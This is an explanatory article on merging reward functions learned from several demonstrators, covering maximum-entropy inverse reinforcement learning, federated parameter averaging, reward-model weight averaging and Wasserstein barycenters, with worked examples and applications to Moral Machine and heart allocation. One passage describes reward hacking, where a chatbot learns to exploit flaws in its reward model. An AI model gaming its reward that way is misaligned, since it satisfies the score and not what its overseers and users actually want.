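# Combining Reward Functions Learned from Different Demonstrators: Parameter Averaging, Wasserstein Barycenters and Whose Preferences the Result Reflects

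## What does it mean to learn one reward function from several demonstrators?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a goal from behaviour. A program observes a demonstrator, which may be a person, a group or another machine, and infers a reward function. This function gives each situation and action a number, high for what the demonstrator seems to seek and low for what it seems to avoid. A robot can then choose actions that make those numbers large over time. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks whose goals are hard to write down.

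There is often more than one demonstrator. For example, a manufacturer may have robots in a thousand homes, each learning from a different household, and may want one reward function for all of them. Someone must then choose a rule for combining the thousand learned reward functions. Millard and Baheri (2026), in *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, compare parameter averaging, which takes the mean of the numbers that define each reward function, with the Wasserstein barycenter, which treats each reward function as mass spread over situations and finds the spread closest to all of them. Whether either result should count as a common goal depends on why the demonstrators differed, which is often impossible to determine from their behaviour alone.

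### A robot, two routes and a rug

A household robot has to travel from the kitchen to its charging dock. Its *state* is everything relevant about its situation at one moment, such as its position and battery charge. Its *actions* are the moves it can make. The *dynamics* of the flat give the probability of each next state after each action, since the robot may slip on a polished floor. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

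The reward function R(s,a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. What the robot tries to make large is the discounted return,

R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. The best policy has the highest expected return. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from R and searches for that policy; IRL starts from a policy, or from a record of someone following one, and searches for R.

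Most work on combining reward functions uses linear rewards. A designer picks *features*, measured properties φ(s,a) of a situation and action, and the reward is R(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where the parameter vector θ lists one weight per feature. Suppose the robot's two features count steps and rug tiles crossed, and θ = (−1, −4), so each step subtracts one point and each rug tile subtracts four more. One route to the dock takes four steps and crosses one rug tile. The other goes through the hallway, takes seven steps and avoids the rug. Ignoring discounting because the trip is so short, the totals are −8 and −7, so the hallway route has the higher reward.

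### From behaviour back to reward

Suppose now that nobody has told the robot the weights. Its owner steers it by remote control, and on nine trips out of ten takes the hallway. A perfect planner would never mix the two routes unless they tied, so the learner needs some account of imperfect choice. The most common one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for a probability distribution over whole trajectories whose average feature counts match the demonstrator's. Many distributions do, and they took the one with the highest entropy, which commits itself to no preference beyond what the counts require. It has the form

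P(trajectory) = exp(total reward of the trajectory) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7. (Where actions have random outcomes the formula needs a correction for the dynamics, and the version in the 2008 paper is an approximation.)

The learner then looks for the θ that makes the recorded trips most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts that the current θ predicts. With θ = (−1, −4), the model predicts the hallway 73% of the time, for an average of 6.2 steps and 0.27 rug tiles per trip. The owner's trips average 6.7 steps and 0.1 rug tiles. The difference is (+0.5, −0.17), so the learner reduces the penalty on steps, increases the penalty on rug tiles, and repeats until the counts match. The learned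 behaviour then gets the same return as the owner's under the owner's real weights, whatever they are, provided that the real reward is linear in the same features.

Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns, and fitted one parameter vector to all the trips as the drivers' "collective utility function". On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road. Treating the 25 drivers as one evidently predicts their routes well, but this result is much weaker evidence that they wanted the same thing, because the average can be high even if one driver hates motorways.

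Demonstrators also differ in how reliably they pick the better option. The rationality parameter β represents this reliability by multiplying the reward in the formula, which becomes exp(β × reward). At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Many papers apply the formula to single actions, using the return that follows each action in place of the reward, and call such a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational.

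β and the size of the reward affect the owner's choices only through their product. The owner's nine trips in ten imply that β times the gap in reward between the routes is about 2.2 (the logarithm of nine). That figure fits a fairly careless person who cares a good deal about the rug, but also a careful person who cares less about it. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) use this in a proof in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, where they fold β into the weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can therefore estimate β without a known reward function to calibrate against.

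Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the learner knows a single demonstrator's complete policy, a wrong β only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that assuming too high a β is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating β avoids this. Even a change that only rescales the reward matters once two people's weights are added together, because a vector twice as long has twice the influence on the sum.

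### Why behaviour never fixes the reward

The trips leave more than the scale of the weights undetermined. In the two-route flat, the odds depend only on three times the weight on steps minus the weight on the rug, and any pair of weights that makes this quantity 2.2 fits the owner's choices perfectly. One such pair is (−1, −5.2), which describes someone who dislikes both delay and dirt on the rug. Another is (0.66, −0.22), which describes someone who mildly enjoys long trips. A learner that starts from zero and follows the gradient ends at the second pair, because every update moves the two weights in the ratio 3 to −1. This mistake doesn't affect the robot's behaviour in the two-route flat, but in a flat with two rug-free routes the robot will prefer the longer one.

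Richer data would narrow the choice, but some changes to a reward function leave the best policy the same in any environment. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is adding a constant c to every reward, which raises every return by c/(1−γ), provided the constant keeps accruing after the robot has docked. If it stops accruing at the dock, a positive constant favours longer routes and can change the best policy. A third is *potential-based shaping*, which takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Along a trajectory, what the robot gains on entering a state is subtracted when it leaves, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the robot's actions cannot affect that. If Φ rises towards the dock, the new reward function appears to favour approaching the dock, but the best policy is unchanged.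 Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the idea in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and also proved that any other kind of addition can change the best policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

How much ambiguity remains depends on the demonstrator, and flawed demonstrators are more informative than optimal ones. A demonstrator who always acts optimally shows only which action is best, while one who errs at a known rate also shows how much worse each alternative is by how often they choose it. Skalse and Abate proved that noisy behaviour with a known noise parameter β determines the reward up to shaping and up to redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that preserves its expected value. This remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the reward was learned.

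If the dynamics of a new environment differ even slightly from those of the original, some reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well are as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows. This is a worst case and need not be typical. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of a robot that learns to bake cakes in one kitchen. Two reward functions may lead to identical behaviour there but different behaviour in a kitchen with other options. Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, accept that the data leave a set of candidate reward functions and propose deploying the average of the policies produced by a bounded subset of them.

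Several demonstrators can reduce the ambiguity if they share the same reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single noisy expert determines the reward except for one free number per state. Two experts who pursue the same reward under different dynamics, or with different discount factors, give two sets of equations for that reward. It can then be recovered up to an added constant exactly when a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics and discount factors has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Differences between the experts' environments can therefore help identify the reward, even though they are also a nuisance. However, if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of anyone's actions, no number of experts is enough.

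### Surroundings, skill or values

A second household has the same robot and, as far as the robot's map shows, the same floor plan. Its owner takes the hallway on five trips out of ten. A learner that starts from zero weights stops immediately, because zero weights already predict an even split. It returns θ = (0, 0), which represents an owner with no preferences.

Perhaps a laundry rack blocked the hallway on five of the ten days. This owner dislikes a dirty rug as much as the first one does, and took the hallway whenever it was free. The households differ in their surroundings, but the map doesn't show the difference. If the map had included the rack, the learner would have accounted for it, because the dynamics are an input to the calculation.

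Or perhaps the owner finds the remote control baffling and steers more or less at random, in which case the difference is one of *skill*. Having little data can produce much the same result. Someone with the first owner's habits, observed for only two trips, has an 18% chance of taking each route once, and the learner will then return zeros again.

The last possibility is that the second owner thinks saving three steps is worth crossing one rug tile. This is a difference in *values*, and an even split between the routes reflects what the person wants only in this case.

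The records are the same in every case, with five trips one way and five the other, but how they should be combined depends on the reason for the split. If the reason is laundry, both owners want the hallway, so a combined reward function midway between the two households would be a mistake. If the reason is clumsy steering, the second household's zeros are mostly noise and should count for little. If the owners disagree, a midway function might be a fair compromise or might please neither of them, and we can't find out which by learning the reward functions more accurately.

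Research suggests that each kind of confusion can badly distort the inferred reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the paper's simulations, some such mistakes cancelled out on average, while the worst led the robot towards the opposite of the true reward. Skalse and Abate found that even a slightly wrong model of the dynamics can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

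Separating skill from values is harder still. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into action. The first owner may be a competent planner who wants to spare the rug, but the same trips also fit a perfectly incompetent planner who wants the rug trampled and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second pair, because it is about as simple as the first, and some absurd pairs are simpler. Observing the person in more places may not help either. An assumption about how people err does help, but the data cannot supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this gap to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". They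 also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so the necessary assumptions may be widely shared even if nobody can derive them from behaviour.

The assumption that demonstrators share one true reward is easy to overlook when it is built into a model. Beliaev and Pedarsani give demonstrator i the weights θ* + εᵢ, where θ* is the true reward and εᵢ is that person's error in perceiving it. Only the sum affects behaviour, so adding any amount to θ* and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves the predicted actions unchanged. This is why their result describes θ* as a non-unique best fit. The same equations could also describe a population whose preferences differ, with εᵢ as each person's own taste instead of an error.

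Even one person can give conflicting evidence about what they want. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may have meant it but give in to cake in moments of weakness. Krasheninnikov and colleagues look for a combination of the two rewards that keeps both possibilities open, without deciding which reward is the true one.

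### Why combine reward functions and not data

The taxi study pooled all the drivers' trips before learning a reward function. This was feasible because the drivers used the same road network and the researchers had the map. Each home, however, has its own layout, and a detour makes sense only if the learner knows the floor plan that made it necessary. A central learner would therefore need every household's floor plan as well as every recorded trip.

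*Federated learning* is the usual way around this. Each participant, or *client*, trains a model on its own private data and sends only the model to a server. The server combines the models and normally sends the result back for further rounds of training. The method is also used outside robotics, as in *FedMOA* (2026), a scheme for training language models in which the server merges the clients' model parameters and the weights they place on shared components of reward. Millard and Baheri apply federated learning to IRL with a single round. Each client runs maximum-entropy IRL on its own data and sends its θ to the server, which combines the results.

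They give privacy, limited bandwidth and differences in dynamics as reasons for not pooling. In their pendulum experiment, a client saves bandwidth by transmitting a vector of 64 weights instead of its 50 recorded episodes of up to 200 steps each. The gain in privacy is partial. The vector does not contain the household's floor plan or daily routine, but it still describes what the household appears to want.

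Fusing also has a drawback, because each client has to resolve the ambiguity in its reward function alone, before it sends anything to the server. The solution it reaches depends on what its algorithm favours, so two clients with the same goal may send quite different vectors. The remedy that Rolland and colleagues found requires the experts' policies and dynamics in one place, which a federated system is meant to avoid.

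Millard and Baheri assume that every expert acts on one unknown reward function R*, the shared true reward, while clients differ in their dynamics, their demonstrations and how thoroughly they have trained. Their model therefore allows for differences in surroundings and skill but not in values. Under that assumption R* is the right answer, and a rule for combining rewards can be judged by the distance between R* and the fused reward. If the households want different things, there is no shared R*, so that distance is undefined.

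## How does averaging the parameters work?

To average parameters, the server computes

θ̄ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … = Σ αᵢθᵢ,

where αᵢ is the weight of client i and the weights sum to one. Take the two households whose robots each learned from ten trips. The owner who used the hallway nine times out of ten yielded θ = (0.66, −0.22), and the owner who split evenly yielded (0, 0). With equal weights the server gets (0.33, −0.11), and the maximum-entropy formula then predicts the hallway on 75% of trips.

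The rule comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who wanted to train models on phone users' photos and typing without collecting either. In each round of their algorithm, *federated averaging*, the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients and takes a weighted mean of the models they return. Client k gets the weight nₖ/n, its share of all the training examples. This weighting follows from their aim of minimizing the average error over all examples, wherever they are stored. Because it treats examples rather than people equally, a household that records thirty trips has three times the weight of one that records ten, which is reasonable if both pursue the same goal and harder to defend if they don't.

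If every client takes part and makes a single gradient step per round, averaging is the same as training on the pooled data. Client k moves from the current parameters w to w − ηgₖ, where gₖ is its gradient and η the step size. The mean of the results, weighted by each client's share nₖ/n of the data, is w − ηΣ(nₖ/n)gₖ, which is also the result of one gradient step on all the data. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps between rounds, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, but averaging then only approximates pooled training.

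At the far end of this range, each client trains to completion and the server averages once, as in Millard and Baheri. McMahan and colleagues note that in the worst case a single average is no better than a model one client could have trained alone, even if all the clients' data come from the same source. For the two households, averaging gives a slightly different result from training on the pooled trips. Fourteen of their twenty trips went through the hallway, so a learner trained on all twenty would predict 70%, rather than the 75% that averaging gives.

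Averaging has nevertheless been the default. Millard and Baheri know of no earlier work on federated IRL that combined the clients' models any other way. Pereira and Amini (2025), in *Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Barycenters*, describe averaging as the usual method in federated reinforcement learning too, where clients share what they have learned about how to act.

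### Averaging weights also averages rewards

For linear rewards the rule has a simple meaning. If all clients use the same features φ, then for every state and action

Σ αᵢRᵢ(s,a) = Σ αᵢ(θᵢ·φ(s,a))
= (Σ αᵢθᵢ)·φ(s,a) = θ̄·φ(s,a).

The averaged parameters therefore give exactly the average of the clients' reward functions, even in situations that no client visited. All clients must use the same features, in the same order and units. If one household counts rug tiles and another measures metres of rug, the sum in the second line is meaningless.

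A return is a sum of rewards, so in any given home, a policy's expected return under θ̄ is also the weighted average of its expected returns under the clients' separate reward functions. A robot that maximises this return therefore maximises a weighted sum of what the demonstrators appear to want. Economists call this utilitarianism, the rule that ranks options by total welfare. But the learning algorithm determines the units of welfare, so a demonstrator with a longer parameter vector has more influence on the total.

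Averaging also handles one kind of ambiguity fairly well. The vectors (−1, −5.2) and (0.66, −0.22) fit the hallway owner's trips equally well, and so does their mean, (−0.17, −2.71). If one client learns the first vector and another learns the second, averaging them therefore won't worsen predictions in the flat where they learned. In a flat with two rug-free routes, the mean favours the shorter one, as it should if the owner dislikes delay, but its penalty per step is about a sixth of the penalty under (−1, −5.2).

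### Why the rule breaks for neural networks

Many reward functions are neural networks, which compute their own features in layers of hidden units. Training does not fix the order of these units. Suppose a small network has one hidden unit that counts steps and another that counts rug tiles, and it multiplies their outputs by −1 and −4. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, with the multipliers swapped to match. Both compute the same reward function and give the hallway −7 and the rug route −8.

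Averaging the two networks parameter by parameter gives a new network in which each hidden unit computes half the steps plus half the rug tiles, and each multiplier is −2.5. The reward is −2.5 × (steps + rug tiles), which comes to −17.5 for the hallway and −12.5 for the rug route. The average therefore ranks the rug route higher, even though the two original networks agree perfectly and rank the hallway higher. A layer of 200 units has 200! equivalent orderings, so networks trained separately have almost no chance of ending up with the same one.

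McMahan and colleagues saw this failure when they trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. Averaging two networks that had started from different random parameters produced a network much worse than either. When both started from the same random parameters, the average had a significantly lower error on the full training set than the better of the two. The shared starting point evidently kept the units in corresponding roles. Another remedy is to match the units of separately trained networks before averaging, an approach that Pereira and Amini trace to earlier work on fusing models.

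### Reward models that can be averaged

Chatbot developers use a neural *reward model*, a language model that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which a labeller has marked the better one, and the chatbot then trains to earn high scores. The chatbot learns to exploit any flaws in the reward model, a problem called reward hacking. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trained several reward models from one pre-trained language model, varying settings such as the learning rate and the order of the data, and averaged their parameters.

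They found that averaging two such models produced a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies. Not all neural networks have this property, which is called *linear mode connectivity*. Ramé and colleagues attribute it to the shared pre-training, which keeps the models close together, and report that it fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random start. The digit networks were small and were trained for only 240 updates, which may be why a shared random start was enough for them.

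In the main experiment, which involved summarising online posts, a language model trained against the average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. A larger language model judged the comparisons and had also supplied the training preferences, so the figure measures agreement with that model's preferences. Ramé and colleagues expect the average to have any flaw that all the reward models share, such as favouring long summaries.

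Their explanation of why averaging helps bears on whose preferences survive. In their simplified model, a network selects features in one stage and weights them in the next. If a fraction p of the training runs learns a feature, averaging the parameters multiplies that feature's strength by p in each stage, or p² overall. Averaging the models' scores instead would multiply it by p only once. Under parameter averaging, a feature that nine runs in ten learn keeps 81% of its strength, while one that a single run in ten learns keeps 1%.

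All the runs learned from the same comparisons, so a feature that few of them picked up was probably noise. When Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the labels, averaged parameters reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaged scores did, and were more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar models. They also suggest merging reward models trained on different groups of labellers, where the same arithmetic could do harm. If the simplified model holds, averaging parameters would give a concern that appears in only one group in ten a weight of a hundredth, while averaging the groups' scores would give it a tenth.

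Later work treats weight averaging as useful under certain conditions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that it avoids the need to run several reward models at once. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a reward model whose parallel sub-networks are merged by weighted averaging after training, and warns that merging may reduce variance but add bias, provided the sub-networks' errors are diverse and compatible. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers averaged a reward model for images with the pre-trained model it came from. The merged model was no better at predicting preferences, and its visual understanding was worse than linear interpolation between the two original models' scores would predict. A shared origin therefore doesn't guarantee that averaging will work, and developers have to test each merged model.

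### Averaging 1.3 million people

None of these difficulties arises for linear models with shared features. The largest worked example of averaging across people, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), uses such models. Its data come from Moral Machine, a website about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session and chose which of two groups the car should spare in each. The data set contained 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people. Although these are stated choices rather than demonstrations of driving, learning from them also produces a vector of weights for each person.

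Each outcome x had 23 features. Two recorded whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians and whether they were crossing legally. Twenty counted characters of different types, including pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors and dogs, and the last was the total number of characters. For person i, the model draws the utility of outcome x from a bell curve with mean θᵢ·x and variance ½, and the person picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over z is then

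P(x over z) = Φ(θᵢ·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this a probit model. A utility gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. Noothigattu and colleagues found each person's θᵢ by maximum likelihood, then took the plain mean of all 1.3 million vectors. They wanted a single summary because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.

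Their argument for the mean begins from a different ideal. Given some set of outcomes, each person's model implies a probability for every possible ranking of them. A fair summary, they reasoned, would reproduce the average of these probabilities, with every person counting equally. They saw no straightforward way to compute the best such summary, so they looked for one that matches the average *utility* of each outcome. If the draws are independent, the average of N people's utilities for x follows a bell curve with mean θ̄·x and variance 1/(2N). The summary model with parameters θ has mean θ·x and variance ½. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then

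(θ̄·x − θ·x)² + a constant,

and θ = θ̄ minimises it for every x. This is their Proposition 5.1.

The proof is correct, but switching from rankings to utilities leaves out disagreement between people. The variance 1/(2N) shrinks towards zero as more people join, however much they differ, because it measures only the noise in each person's choices. The mean vector and the average choice probabilities can also favour different outcomes. Suppose two people favour x over z by a utility gap of 1 and a third favours z by a gap of 3. The average gap is −⅓, so the mean vector selects z, even though the average probability of choosing x over z is 56%.

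After the mean is calculated, the car computes θ̄·x for every available outcome and chooses the one with the highest value. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that nearly any common voting rule, applied to the rankings that the summary model generates, would make this outcome a winner. The rule must treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and moving an outcome up in someone's ranking must not make it lose. They take this as a solution to the old problem of choosing between voting rules, but it works only because averaging has already replaced 1.3 million people with one imaginary voter whose choices vary at random around θ̄. In real electorates, different rules give different winners because voters disagree, and averaging removes that disagreement before the theorem applies.

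### What 98.2% agreement measures

To find out how much the summary loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared it with a vote among the individual models, using the *Borda count*. With m options, each voter gives m − 1 points to their favourite, m − 2 to the next and so on down to 0 for the last, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C last, while two rank B first, C second and A last. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins because nobody ranks it last, even though a majority rank A first. With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote.

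Polling every model in every dilemma would have taken too long, so the researchers repeatedly drew a person at random and then a ranking from that person's model. Over 3,000 test cases, the mean vector and the Borda count gave the same winner 98.2% of the time with two outcomes, and agreement fell gradually to 95.1% with ten. Conflicts like the three-person example were therefore rare in this population.

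The comparison starts from the fitted models, so it does not test whether those models describe the people accurately. Each person's model has 23 weights fitted to about 14 choices, which Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge may be too few. In their simulations with 20 features and 30 choices per person, decisions based on the learned models matched those based on the true preferences only 74.6% of the time. With so little data, for many people, some weight vector will fit all their answers perfectly. Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, because making the vector longer always improves the fit. Unless a penalty limits the vector's length, that length depends on when the computer stops optimizing. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out in the mean, and it probably does, but averaging also cancels opposing convictions.

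Agreement with the majority vote also doesn't measure whether the system serves any minority. Suppose 70% of users would always spare the passengers and 30% would always spare the pedestrians. A rule that matched the 70% in every dilemma would agree with the majority vote every time, and the 30% would never prevail. Later critics of the system raised this weakness. The simulated populations would not have exposed it either, because the researchers drew every simulated person's weights from a single bell curve around a common centre, with no opposing camps. They do mention that the population could be summarised with a small number of vectors instead of one.

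### A transplant policy from 26 vectors

A recent medical application asked far fewer people more questions each. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 volunteers from academic communities to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result was a set of six figures, such as the life years gained per donor and the share of disadvantaged patients who receive a heart. An algorithm chose each question based on earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person to produce a vector of six weights.

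The fitted vectors predicted people's answers to ten further questions 75.8% of the time, or 80% excluding cases that participants had called too close to decide. For the 13 participants who explained their reasoning, the researchers also gave the answers and explanations to language models. The best model predicted 79.2% of the further answers, compared with 82.3% for the linear weights. Linearity was therefore a reasonable assumption here, and it makes the average of the vectors equal to the average of the utilities.

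Before averaging, Zilberstein and colleagues scale every vector to length one so that nobody counts for more merely because their vector is longer. They justify the mean by the identity above, since maximising the averaged utility maximises average welfare as measured by the scaled vectors. They also show that if every person's vector lies within a distance ε of the truth, so does the mean. They say that other rules, including ones designed for fairness or to discourage lying, could replace the mean.

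The average weights, which sum to one, were 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.12 for the chance of a transplant within a year. Patients who are hard to match for biological reasons got 0.10, patients from poor communities 0.09, and short transport distances 0.04. The weight for hard-to-match patients had a standard deviation of 0.16. Because no weight can be negative, a standard deviation that much larger than the mean implies that a few participants cared a great deal about these patients and most cared little, so the mean of 0.10 describes neither group well.

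The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged utility and simulated it on records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, while the current US policy achieved 66%. Both percentages are calculated using the averaged weights, but the improvement hardly depends on them, because the new policy did better on five of the six objectives and worse only on transport distance. The weights matter more in the comparison with a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most life years to gain. A participant who cared only about life years would have chosen the simple policy, which gained slightly more of them per donor, 10.21 against 10.10. But it gave hearts to 60.8% of patients from poor communities, compared with 66.2% under the policy trained on the average.

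## How does optimal-transport fusion work?

When a server averages reward functions, the fused reward at each place depends only on the rewards the clients gave that place. Suppose two clients pursue the same goal, but one has learned to place it one step too far left and the other one step too far right. Their average has two weak peaks, with the goal in the gap between them. Optimal-transport fusion accounts for which places are near each other, so it can put a single peak in the middle. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving mass from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible, a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781.

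### The cost of moving a pile

Take five places in a row, one step apart. Demonstrator A's reward function gives one unit to place 2 and nothing elsewhere, or (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Demonstrator B's gives one unit to place 4, or (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Think of each unit as a pile of sand. The squared *Wasserstein distance* between two arrangements μ and ν is the least total cost of turning one into the other, when moving sand costs its mass times the square of the distance it travels:

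W₂²(μ, ν) = min Σ d(x,y)² γ(x,y).

Here γ(x,y) is the amount moved from x to y, and the minimum is over all plans that use up exactly μ and produce exactly ν. Turning A's pile into B's means moving one unit two places, so the squared distance is 4. If B had rewarded place 3, the squared distance would be 1. Comparing the two lists entry by entry misses this difference, because the squared differences add up to 2 wherever B's pile is, unless it is on place 2.

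The distance d is called the *ground metric*, and the designer has to choose it. For places in a row, the number of steps between them is an obvious choice. A household robot's state includes its battery charge as well as its position, so the designer must decide how many percentage points of charge count as the same distance as a metre of floor. The designer must also decide whether two spots on either side of a wall are close together.

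The *Wasserstein barycenter* of several arrangements is the one with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to them:

μ̄ = the μ that minimises Σ αᵢ W₂²(μ, μᵢ).

For A and B with equal weights, one candidate is the ordinary average, (0, ½, 0, ½, 0). Turning it into A's arrangement means moving half a unit two places, at a transport cost of ½ × 2² = 2. The same is true for B's, so the weighted sum is 2. Another candidate puts the whole unit at place 3, one step from each pile. Its weighted sum is 1, the lowest possible. If A had three quarters of the weight, the best position for the pile would be 2½.

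Both rules therefore produce a mean. The average of two lists minimises the total squared difference from their entries, while the barycenter minimises the total squared transport distance from the distributions being combined. Martial Agueh and Guillaume Carlier introduced the barycenter in this form in 2011.

### Averaging positions instead of heights

On a line there is an exact formula, which Peyré (2025) derives in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. Sweep from left to right and record where each successive grain of sand lies. The *quantile function* Q(r) is the first place at which the share of mass passed so far reaches r. The cheapest plan on a line never lets grains overtake each other, so it matches the grain at level r in one arrangement with the grain at level r in the other. This gives

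W₂²(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ (Q_μ(r) − Q_ν(r))² dr,

and the barycenter's quantile function is the weighted average of the inputs' quantile functions, Q̄(r) = Σ αᵢQᵢ(r). Ordinary averaging keeps every grain where it is and averages the heights of the piles. The barycenter averages the positions of the grains.

Forecasters face the same choice when they combine two probability forecasts. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls averaging heights "vertical averaging" and averaging quantiles "horizontal averaging". *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares the two methods on a bell curve centred on 1 with standard deviation 0.25 and another centred on 3 with standard deviation 0.5. With equal weights, averaging heights gives a curve with two peaks, near 1 and 3, while averaging quantiles gives a single bell curve centred on 2 with standard deviation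 0.375.

In two or more dimensions there is usually no such formula, and a computer has to search for the barycenter. *Discrete Wasserstein Barycenters* (2015) proves that when every input consists of finitely many piles, the barycenter's piles stand at weighted averages of the inputs' positions, taking one position from each input. That still leaves too many places to search, since six clients with 3,360 positions each give about 10²¹ combinations. Peyré notes that only a small number of them need to hold any mass, but nobody knows in advance which. In practice, programmers usually fix a grid first and compute only how much mass each grid point gets.

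### From parameter vectors to piles

Millard and Baheri apply the barycenter to reward functions. As in parameter averaging, each client learns a parameter vector θᵢ by maximum-entropy IRL, with a penalty on the vector's squared length, and sends it to the server.

The server then evaluates every client's reward function, θᵢ·φ(s,a), on a shared grid of states and actions. This requires an environment similar to the clients' own, which Millard and Baheri call a probe set. In continuous tasks, they divide each variable into intervals. Their pendulum grid has 32 angles, 21 angular velocities and 5 actions, or 3,360 points.

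The result is a list of numbers for each client, but it is not yet a distribution of mass. Some rewards may be negative, and the totals may differ. The squared Wasserstein distance is defined only for non-negative arrangements with equal totals, and *Optimal Transport Based Seismic Inversion* (2020) describes the mathematical extensions to functions with negative values as quite limited. Millard and Baheri therefore *shift and normalise*. They add the same constant σ to every entry, large enough to make all of them positive, and divide by the total:

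p = (r + σ) / Z(r), where Z(r) is the sum of r + σ over all grid points.

With σ = 0.1, A's list becomes (0.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Dividing by its total, 1.5, gives (1, 11, 1, 1, 1)/15. B's list likewise becomes (1, 1, 1, 11, 1)/15. In each list, every place now has a little sand, and the goal has most of it.

The quantile formula gives the exact barycenter of these two arrangements. The table lists the grains from left to right, in fifteenths of the total mass.

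| Levels (fifteenths) | Position in A | Position in B | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 2½ |
| 3 to 12 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 to 13 | 3 | 4 | 3½ |
| 13 to 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 to 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Nine fifteenths of the mass, or 0.6, ends up at place 3, which neither demonstrator rewarded. Place 3 is a good estimate of the goal if A and B were both aiming imprecisely at the same one, but if they want different things, it may be a place neither would choose.

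Two slices, each a fifteenth of the mass, are at 2½ and 3½, which are not on the grid. If the barycenter may use only the five places, the slice at 2½ can move equally well to place 2 or 3, and the slice at 3½ to place 3 or 4. The grid barycenter is therefore not unique, and place 3 can hold anything from 0.6 to 0.73 of the mass. Splitting both slices evenly between their neighbouring places gives (1, 1½, 10, 1½, 1)/15.

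### Sinkhorn iterations

Real grids have several dimensions, so the server needs a general algorithm. The exact problem is a linear programme, a large optimisation with one unknown for every pair of places. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, called its cost prohibitive beyond a few hundred places and proposed a smoothed version that is several orders of magnitude faster. It minimises

Σ d(x,y)² γ(x,y) − ε H(γ),

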